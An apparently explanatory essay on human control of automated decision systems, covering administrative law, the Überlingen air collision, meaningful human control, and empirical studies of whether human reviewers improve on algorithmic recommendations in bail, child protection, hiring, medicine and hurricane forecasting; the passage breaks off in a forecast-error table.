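For more than a century, American law has tried to separate general rules from decisions about individual cases. In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), property owners challenged a special tax the city had charged them for paving a street. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Denver could decide to pave the street without giving them a hearing. But when the city worked out how much each owner owed, it had to let them argue their case, and written complaints were not enough.

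In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a property owner was not entitled to a hearing before Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule affects a large group, its members can't all have "a direct voice in its adoption" and have to rely on their political power over the officials who make it.

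Lawyers call these two activities rulemaking and adjudication, which correspond roughly to the policy loop and the execution loop. Each has its own protections. The public can usually comment on a proposed rule, while someone whose case is being decided can expect notice and a hearing.

In practice, making policy and deciding cases have always overlapped. Agencies can make policy by deciding cases, and the National Labor Relations Board has made most of its policy that way. Michael Lipsky, who studied "street-level bureaucrats", argued in a 1980 book that the routines of front-line officials effectively become the policy. These officials have too many cases, too little time and conflicting goals, so they develop shortcuts. If the police on a certain road never stop anyone driving under 110 kilometres an hour where the limit is 100, the real limit is 110, though no legislature voted for it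 and anyone who read only the written law would miss it.

Automation mixes making rules with deciding cases in another way, because it moves discretion to the people who design the system. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that automated systems do both at once, without the protections of either. The programmers of Colorado's benefits system, for example, changed more than 900 rules while turning them into code.

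Citron imagines a 60-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then sleeps on the streets. Under federal law she is homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps. A caseworker enters her details and has to state whether she is a "beggar", although no federal or state policy requires this. The system classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, or the programmers may have wrongly excluded anyone who had stayed with relatives. The answer about begging may also have counted against her.

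If the caseworker got the facts wrong, the woman should have a hearing. If the programmers created a new rule, she and everyone else should have had a chance to comment on it. But the system keeps no record of how it reached its decision, so she can't tell which protection she was denied.

A hearing might not help her much anyway. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due partly by weighing the benefit of extra safeguards against their cost. Suppose the woman is losing $1,000 a year, and an expert would charge $40,000 to find the fault in the code. Citron expected courts to refuse that kind of expense. But if the same fault affects 2,000 people in the same way, they lose $2 million a year between them, and a single investigation could help them all.

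The execution loop can also influence the policy loop. Citron reports that IT specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. The officials still chose the policy, but concerns about automation had narrowed their options.

#### What administrative law adds

Citron's argument actually depends on the difference between rules and cases. The programmers' actions were serious because they were making rules without the authority or public scrutiny that rulemaking requires. Citron's proposed remedies also preserve both loops. Systems would record each step of a decision so that claimants could contest it, and agencies would test the code and open it to public examination.

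Administrative law also offers a fuller version of the policy loop than the weapons article, which covers only whether people initiate or approve the rules. An American agency normally has to go through notice and comment, and then defend its choice in court if someone sues.

Courts have worked out how a rule can settle part of a case. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a table that the Social Security Administration used in disability claims. Officials looked up an applicant's age, education, work experience and physical capacity in the table to determine whether suitable jobs existed. The Court allowed this, so the agency didn't need to call a job-market expert at every hearing. Applicants could still dispute the facts about themselves or argue that the table didn't fit their situation. An agency could treat an algorithm's output the same way.

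This answers Citron's problem well but Lipsky's less well, because caseworkers' habits form without anyone proposing them or inviting comments. But software may make those habits easier to spot. If an office logs every override and finds that caseworkers reverse most fraud flags on seasonal workers, managers can write that exception into the rule, where the public can see it and object.

An agency that doesn't understand its own software has a deeper problem. Legislatures let agencies make rules largely because agencies have expertise. Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies can abandon that expertise when they automate, which undermines the reason for giving them authority. They would still let agencies use such tools, but only to strengthen what makes an agency legitimate.

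### Policy without a commander

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons names the officials who must approve a weapon, but climate policy has no comparable list. A parliament may set the emissions target while ministries propose measures, cities plan bus services, and courts strike down some of these decisions. Private companies may build the software that all of them use. Saying that "humans" are in the policy loop does not specify who can change which decisions.

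Machen and Pearce (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, fear that AI will leave fewer people with real influence over these decisions. They worry in part that software will narrow the options before debate begins. It may do this by searching for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those that no alternative can beat on one goal without doing worse on another.

Suppose a government is comparing four climate plans:

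| Plan | Cut in emissions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $10 billion |
| B | 50% | $16 billion |
| C | 60% | $30 billion |
| D | 45% | $20 billion |

Software can safely discard plan D, because B cuts emissions more for less money. The other three are Pareto-optimal, and no calculation can rank them until someone decides how much a further cut in emissions is worth. If a programmer has already set that value, ministers may see only plan B, labelled "optimal", and never learn that they had a choice.

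Machen and Pearce draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that democracy needs a contest between opponents who accept each other's positions as legitimate. They also worry about knowledge that doesn't fit into a dataset. For example, software that manages farmland for higher yields and lower emissions may displace inherited farming practices that benefit the wider ecosystem. People can now question a chatbot about IPCC reports, but that gives them no say in what governments do.

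When a government declares an emergency, a particular body usually gains extra powers for a limited period, so people know whom to hold accountable and when the powers should end. Machen and Pearce think AI could bring in a kind of emergency government through ordinary administration, with no single body in charge and no end date.

These are predictions, and the evidence for them comes mostly from other fields. In 2020, for example, British students protested against a model that had calculated their exam grades, and the government gave way. Machen and Pearce use a chart from the IT company Cognizant to show how AI might shape each stage of expert advice, but the chart is better evidence of what the company wants to sell than of what governments do. The history of RAINS, the model behind the 1994 sulphur treaty, is evidence against the predictions. Negotiators used it to compare several targets,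 which gave them more to argue about.

Machen and Pearce end with four principles for using AI in climate governance:

- Develop AI for specific domains, and treat it as one source of knowledge among many.
- Subject its findings to political debate among both experts and the public, including debate between opponents.
- Give experts and the public more scope to deliberate within the AI's decision-making process, so that they can challenge the values built into it.
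- Recognise and value knowledge that is hard to quantify.

These principles are mostly about the policy loop. They bring more people into it and give them more to decide, which suggests that the idea can apply where there is no commander, as with the sulphur treaty. Asking who controls each choice (the goal, the options, the weights, the data) is more useful than asking whether people control the policy as a whole.

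But the principles include no rule for who decides when the participants disagree. A commander can settle a disagreement with an order, and a parliament can settle one with a vote, but parliaments rarely vote on the weights in a model. Dividing up the choices may also let each person defend their own part while leaving nobody responsible for the result.

### Speed, appeals and adversaries

The weapons article allows people to give up approving each shot when combat is too fast for them. Most civilian decisions are much slower and differ from combat in other ways. The table compares missile defence with a benefit claim and with an equally fast civilian task.

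| | Missile defence | Benefit claim | Avoiding a mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to decide** | Seconds | Days or weeks | Seconds |
| **Reversing a mistake** | Impossible | Often possible with back payments, though not after an eviction | Impossible |
| **Appeal** | None before the shot | Usually available | None before the manoeuvre |
| **Adversary** | An enemy who wants the system to fail | Some claimants who cheat | None |
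| **Rights of those affected** | The laws of war, but no hearing | Reasons and a hearing | Safety rules, but no say in the manoeuvre |

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. It estimates the time until a possible collision by dividing the distance between two planes by the speed at which they are closing. Two jets 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 30 seconds. If a collision looks likely, the systems on the two planes coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other gets an instruction to descend. The pilots should begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds.

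#### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Tupolev carried 69 people, most of them Russian schoolchildren, and the Boeing had two pilots. The Swiss controller responsible for both planes was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled part of the system that warns controllers of conflicts.

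The controller noticed the danger 43 seconds before impact and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, who didn't know what TCAS had advised and repeated the instruction. Both planes descended until they collided, and all 71 people aboard died.

The planes would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The system gives the two crews opposite instructions, so if one crew follows its own judgement instead, the other crew can cause a fatal collision by obeying. A reviewer who overrides a benefits decision does not put the next claimant at risk in this way.

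The Tupolev's pilots had some support for their decision in their flight manual, which described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional one. Germany's accident investigators found that the rules of international bodies, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The violent manoeuvre that avoided the collision injured about 100 people.

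In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, clarified that pilots must follow the system even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Engineers later made the software better at reversing its instructions when one crew does the opposite of what it advised.

Civilian aviation therefore ended up close to missile defence, where people set the rule beforehand because nobody has time to reconsider it. Yet on most airliners a pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre. By the definition in the weapons article, the pilot is in the loop, but ICAO has told pilots not to use the discretion this gives them. Anyone who looked only at the pilot's formal power would misunderstand how the system works.

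Speed is only part of why this arrangement is reasonable. TCAS needs only a few facts, such as the planes' altitudes and the distance between them, and engineers can test it on huge numbers of simulated encounters. Both crews also want to avoid a collision, whereas an enemy would study the rule and look for a way around it. Some tax evaders do this, which is one reason for German tax offices to check some returns at random. People would have much less reason to trust a rule written in advance for a fast decision about something messier, such as whether a person in a crowd is dangerous.

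The two loops are still useful for describing civilian decisions, but the weapons article's advice about when to rely on each does not automatically apply to them. A benefits office that leaves out case-level review can't cite lack of time the way a ship's crew can, so it needs another justification, such as evidence that reviewers make the decisions worse.

### Carrying control from one field to another

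In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (*Regulation & Governance*, 2021), Firlej and Taeihagh compared American policy on autonomous weapons and autonomous vehicles, sorting the policies into direct and indirect human control. In defence, people fear losing control over life and death, while in transport many see removing the human driver as the main benefit. They concluded that detailed rules and standards have to differ between fields. This conclusion supports the objection about conditions, though the study also suggests that one vocabulary can cover both fields.

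Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, wanted a single standard for every field. They argued that being in the loop isn't enough, because a person may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light comes on. They proposed two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
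- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may justifiably hold them responsible.

An image classifier can fail the tracking condition and still look successful. Researchers trained one to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which most of the wolves stood in snow. The classifier seemed to work, but it relied on the snow and would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. A fraud detector that relies on foreign surnames could fail in the same way, even if it scored well on past cases.

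Tracing comes from the philosophy of responsibility. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choices at the moment of a crash, but we trace the blame back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person to a chain of people and machines. In their example, a pilot has a duty to check beforehand whether a collision-avoidance system will let them do what they should, but has to rely on engineers and inspectors. If an engineer or inspector failed, responsibility may lie with that person instead.

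After the Überlingen crash, people first blamed the controller. A man whose wife and two children had died in the crash killed the controller in 2004. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company of negligent homicide. The tracing condition would direct attention to people like them before a crash, because it is partly meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm.

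The tracing condition can fail even when everyone involved is competent and means well, because the people who understand a system's limits may not be the people who accept responsibility for using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen in a benefits office. Programmers may know that their software misreads irregular wages and expect caseworkers to correct the errors, while the caseworkers assume that the software can handle such wages.

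Neither condition requires a person to review each case. The reasons a system tracks may be those of legislators or designers rather than its operator. People can therefore, in principle, control a system entirely through the policy loop, but someone has to understand the system well enough, and signing a document doesn't prove that they do. The conditions also don't guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both.

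#### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition is hard to apply where there is no commander, because it requires a system to respond to the "relevant" reasons and people disagree about which those are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and, for a self-driving car, would put the traffic rules society has adopted ahead of a driver's personal interpretation of them. A welfare ministry may have no agreed priority between preventing fraud and paying people quickly.

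Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the problem remains even when everyone agrees on the relevant reasons, because some choices have no best answer. A person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't exactly equal either, since a slightly higher salary for lawyers wouldn't settle the matter. A system that must produce a single recommendation hides the fact that neither option is better.

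Kozlovski leaves open how a system should handle such choices. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people facing them can commit themselves to an option and so give themselves a reason to prefer it. This has some appeal for a private decision, because the person who makes the commitment also lives with it. Choosing between climate plans A, B and C is harder, because whoever commits to one also commits millions of other people. They need authority to do that, which software can't give anyone, although it can show ministers that the choice is open.

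## Whether reviewers improve on the recommendation

The disagreement over where people should exercise control depends partly on whether reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. A reviewer may be right or wrong to change a recommendation, so an agency can't judge its reviewers by how often they make changes.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a share *e* of a system's recommendations is wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones, but mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. If each case has only two possible outcomes, such as paying a claim or refusing it, the share of final decisions that are wrong is

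e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The reviewer misses an error in e(1 − c) of cases and introduces one in (1 − e)f of cases. Review reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f.

The table shows what happens with a reviewer who catches 40% of the mistakes and wrongly overturns only 5% of the correct recommendations.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | System wrong 10% of the time | System wrong 2% of the time |
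|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations the reviewer corrects | 40 | 8 |
| Right recommendations the reviewer overturns | 45 | 49 |
| Wrong final decisions | 105 | 61 |

The reviewer raises the error rate from 10% to 10.5% with the weaker system, and from 2% to 6.1% with the stronger one. The reviewer's skill is the same in both columns, but the stronger system gives the reviewer fewer mistakes to catch and more correct recommendations to wrongly overturn. To avoid raising the stronger system's error rate, this reviewer would have to overturn no more than about one in 120 of its correct recommendations.

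Put more simply, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In this example, 47% are right with the weaker system and 14% with the stronger one. In practice, reviewers may override a system less often once they learn that it is rarely wrong, but they may also stop looking for its mistakes.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are to refuse a benefit, and a wrongful refusal does *K* times as much harm as a wrongful payment. Review is then worthwhile if *K* × c × e is greater than f × (1 − e). With the weaker system, *K* only has to exceed 1.125, so an agency should keep the reviewer if it considers wrongful refusals more than 12.5% more harmful than wrongful payments. With the stronger system, *K* has to exceed about 6. Choosing *K* is a policy decision, and if nobody makes it openly, each reviewer will apply their own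 value.

### Bail judges and a risk score

American bail judges are useful for studying overrides because they make thousands of similar decisions with a narrow legal aim, which is to release most defendants before trial while limiting the number who miss court or get arrested again. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Software scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

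It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right. A defendant in jail can't miss court, so nobody can observe whether detaining them was necessary. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this in three steps:

1. They used the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants almost at random, so that judges on the same shifts saw similar people.
2. For the defendants at or below each risk score, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested if all of them had gone free. They did this by extrapolating from the judges who released nearly everyone in that group.
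3. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores.

Holding the release rate fixed is important because a judge may override the software simply to release more people. That is a disagreement about the threshold, which belongs to the policy loop. With the rate fixed, the researchers measured only how well judges could tell which defendants were risky.

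About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than chance. Judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The better judges overrode the software about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information that the software lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events, detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

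Few of these judges had much chance to learn the kind of decisive fact that justifies departing from a formula. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. The results are therefore strong evidence against letting officials override a score after reading a file, but weaker evidence against a review in which the person concerned can explain their circumstances.

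#### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, officials in a random half of first court hearings received a risk score and a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 of the trial's cases.

The court's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases even when the court did not see it. Seeing it raised this to about 76%, according to counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues gave in an earlier version of their paper. About a quarter of defendants in each group had to post cash bail, so the recommendation had more effect on who had to pay than on how many did. Seeing the recommendation did not make the court's decisions significantly more accurate at predicting new crimes.

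However, following every recommendation would probably have been worse. The software recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, including many more in which it was unnecessary. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the court's own decisions were preferable if requiring bail unnecessarily does at least 1.78 times as much harm as releasing someone who is then arrested for a new crime. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an AI model that Meta released in 2024, and it too was harsher than the court. Llama 3 is much weaker than today's leading models, so this is weak evidence of how they would do.

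The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found that the score changed decisions. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45%. But across all defendants, 28% of the group with scores committed new crimes, compared with 27% of the group without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed hearings and time in jail did not change significantly either.

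Griffin and colleagues suggested two reasons. The score was poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones, and bail itself seemed to make little difference. They estimated that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even a perfect reviewer could have prevented very little crime. To do better, the county would have had to change the rule itself, which meant asking whether cash bail was worth requiring at all.

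Judges thus did worse than the software in the mid-Atlantic city and better than it in Dane County. Differences in the quality of the scores may explain some of this, but so may differences in the threshold. For the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's threshold to match each judge's release rate. The Dane County comparison kept the local formula, whose recommendations were harsher than the officials' own decisions. A more lenient formula might have prevented many of the unnecessary recommendations without anyone reviewing a case.

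Elsewhere, risk scores have often had little lasting effect on judges. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that a large Texas county's scores reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but the effect disappeared within two months. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, concluded that AI aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far.

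### Child protection teams

The results are more encouraging in child protection, where staff often have important information that the software lacks. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the new reports and decided which families to investigate.

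For a random half of households, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. The software relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services and did not use the new allegation. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

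Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, was also lower in that group, and chance was somewhat less likely to produce a difference that large. But the trial found no significant change in how often people reported the same children again.

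Teams with the score seem to have got better at recognising which children were in danger. The children they decided not to investigate had fewer of the hospital visits in the index than those not investigated in the control group. The teams did not investigate more families overall, and they did not become more likely to investigate those with high scores. Notes from the meetings show that teams with the score talked more about custody, siblings and recent changes, which may explain the improvement. Grimon and Mills think that a summary of the family's history left workers more time to consider the new allegation in light of that history.

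The score may also have corrected a bias in the teams' decisions. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-risk Black child than another child with a similar score, but the rates were about the same when teams had the score. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

This trial is better evidence that a score can help people than that people can improve on it. It had no group in which the software decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group would have fared and concluded that teams with the score would do better than the software alone. Their conclusion is plausible, since the software ignores the allegation and so would send investigators to families with long histories even when the new report was trivial.

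A newer trial in Northampton County also supports giving staff a score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomly varied whether supervisors saw one for 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Unlike the Colorado teams, supervisors who saw the score acted more often when it was high. They directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed.

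#### What staff did with faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether staff notice wrong scores. The county introduced a screening tool in August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. For some time afterwards, the tool miscalculated some scores, partly because a database wrongly returned zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the ones staff saw.

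The tool marked the highest-risk referrals as mandatory to investigate, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. Staff only partly resisted the tool's mistakes. They still investigated 57% of the referrals marked by mistake, compared with 66% of all marked referrals.

Staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the rest. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that range.

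De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that staff could do this because they had heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned the job before the tool existed. People who start work after a tool arrives may not develop the same skill. The error was also unusually easy to catch, because the correct information was in another database. A properly calculated score can still be wrong about a child, and the records may not show the error.

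### Hiring, lending and medicine

A reviewer who sees one application at a time may find discrimination harder to spot than a missing record. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not the AI was biased.

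Participants therefore often rejected advice, but they didn't reject the discriminatory AI's advice more often. They tended to accept suggestions that fitted their own leanings, and in interviews they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If reviewers are equally likely to overturn right and wrong recommendations, *c* equals *f*, and their overrides add errors whenever the system is right more than half the time.

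Changing the AI did more to reduce discrimination than having someone oversee it. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account, reports that decisions showed less gender bias when participants worked with the fair AI, although some bias remained. This supports control through rules, since whoever chose the AI influenced discrimination more than the people reviewing its advice.

Older laboratory studies also suggest that adding a person often lowers accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

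These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, so they predate current models. AI now outperforms people on many more tasks than it did then. If the same pattern holds, review will reduce accuracy more often than it did in those experiments.

There is some evidence from medicine that a person who is less accurate than a model can still contribute. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because the two made different kinds of mistake. If a model misses a disease that several doctors recognise, combining their answers with the model's can still produce the right diagnosis.

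However, the researchers combined diagnoses that had been made separately. A doctor who is asked to approve the model's answer may be swayed by it, which would make their mistakes more alike. A clinic could preserve more of the benefit by having doctors write down their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. The study also used written cases rather than patients, so it could not show whether anyone's health would improve.

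### Why reviewers succeed or fail

Reviewers can trust a system too much or too little. Trusting it too much, known as automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a reviewer misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed suggests that complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse. Reviewers can also show algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make a mistake stop using it even though it is still more accurate than they are.

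In the formula, automation bias lowers *c* and algorithm aversion raises *f*. Telling staff to be more sceptical may achieve little, because they will catch more of the system's mistakes but also overturn more of its correct recommendations. To improve the balance, staff need a better way to tell which recommendations are wrong.

The most promising way for reviewers to improve on a recommendation is to use information the software lacks. The Colorado teams could consider what the caller had just said, while the software used only the family's history. But extra information helps only if it predicts the outcome. The weaker bail judges also had information the software lacked, and it made their decisions worse. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of whether someone will miss court or commit a crime.

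**Selective acceptance** can look like careful judgement. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past. This is a reasonable criticism of such tools, but it applies to almost any family with a history, so workers can use it to justify an override they wanted to make for another reason.

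**Incentives** can also influence which recommendations people accept. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behaviour. The rate of misconduct barely changed, so public scrutiny made these judges more cautious about releasing people without making their decisions more accurate.

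**Workload** limits how much any reviewer can notice. Allegheny County (2024) reports that its hotline makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. In Colorado, about a quarter of the team discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, and the score's benefits were concentrated in those discussions and in other complicated cases. A bail judge who spends less than five minutes on a hearing has little time to find out why a case is unusual.

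A very reliable system may also make its reviewers less attentive. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gave recruiters AI of varying quality and found that those with a low-quality system learned to work with it better and improved their own performance. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this effect. An agency could get a similar effect without making its software worse by occasionally inserting test cases with known mistakes.

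Practice alone doesn't always teach people to disregard poor recommendations. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to do this, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Reviewers in government may have even less chance to learn, because they often don't find out how a case ended.

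#### When agreeing is easier than refusing

Many systems make it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject one. Allegheny staff could investigate a high-scoring family on their own authority but needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Such a barrier may prevent careless overrides, but it also discourages correct ones, and an agency can't tell from the number of overrides which effect is larger.

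Even when officials are free to reject a recommendation, it changes how much blame they risk for their decision. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, beyond any effect of the prediction itself. Albright thinks judges felt safer being lenient because they could point to the recommendation if something went wrong, which they could not do if they had rejected it.

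In June 2017, American immigration authorities changed a risk assessment tool so that it no longer recommended releasing anyone. The tool then recommended detention much more often, but officers overrode that recommendation only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who did decide to release someone. People remained in the execution loop throughout, but they did little to offset a change that someone else had made to the rule.

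### Where review is worth the effort

Reviewers are most likely to help when they have relevant facts the system lacks, enough time to consider them, and no reason to fear accepting or rejecting the recommendation. The system must also be wrong often enough for them to find real mistakes. As systems improve, mistakes will become too rare in more and more routine cases, so agencies will need to choose which cases people review.

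The system in the table that is wrong 2% of the time makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations. If its reviewer checks all 1,000, the number of errors rises to 61. Suppose the agency can identify 50 cases that are doubtful, perhaps because the data conflict or the applicant has raised something unusual, and that these contain 10 of the 20 errors. If the same reviewer, with the same skill, checks only those 50, they correct four errors and introduce two, so the total falls from 20 to 18.

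In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues used a similar approach to work out when officials should see or follow the score. They found that showing the score was worthwhile only for defendants with several high risk scores and a warning about violence. Even the best policy they found reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point, because a weak score can't improve decisions much, however carefully people use it.

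To choose cases well, the agency needs to know where its system fails, and the 50 it chooses may not include mistakes that nobody anticipated. Appeals and a small random sample of the remaining cases can reveal some of these. An agency that logs overrides could also record the specific fact behind each one and later check whether such facts turned out to matter.

Agencies can find out whether their reviewers help, but counting mistakes isn't enough because agencies often can't see what would have happened under the other decision, as with detained defendants. Dane County avoided this problem by withholding the score at random, and other agencies could do the same before making review permanent. Evaluating individual reviewers is much harder. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city handled an average of about 600 cases each, and the researchers still could not reliably identify the best 10%.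 A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the software would therefore not know whom to choose.

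## Hurricane forecasting: reviewing a model that is often more accurate

Unlike a court that detains a defendant, hurricane forecasters always find out whether they were right, because their forecasts don't change the storm's path. Within days, anyone can compare their forecast with a model's. The National Hurricane Center in Miami, which issues the official US forecasts, publishes this comparison every year. Since 2025, one of the models its forecasters review has often predicted a storm's path better than they have.

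### How forecasters make an official forecast

The Center issues a new forecast for each active storm every six hours. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe a cycle that begins at noon, Universal Time. It works roughly like this:

1. Forecasters estimate the storm's position and strength, using satellite images and sometimes measurements from aircraft.
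2. They collect predictions from many models, known as guidance. The main American global model doesn't finish its noon run until about 4 p.m., so software takes the 6 a.m. run and shifts it to match the storm's actual position.
3. A forecaster compares the guidance, including "consensus" aids that combine several models, and decides on a track and wind speeds for the next five days.
4. At 3 p.m. the Center publishes the forecast. A written discussion explains the forecaster's reasoning.

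The forecaster is in the loop, because no model's output becomes the official forecast by itself.

Most of the older models solve equations that describe the atmosphere. AI models, which entered the Center's live forecasting in 2025, instead learn patterns from past weather. Google DeepMind trained its cyclone model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to *WeatherNext* (2026). The model can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so it can run many times and show a range of possible outcomes. It produced 50 scenarios at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. Forecasters see the average of these scenarios alongside their other guidance.

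### Who predicted the track better

The Center issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2025. On average, the storm's centre was 20 nautical miles (37 km) from the predicted position after 12 hours and 162 nautical miles (300 km) after 120 hours. The table compares average track errors, in nautical miles, for the forecasts where DeepMind's model and the other main models were all available.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
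|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
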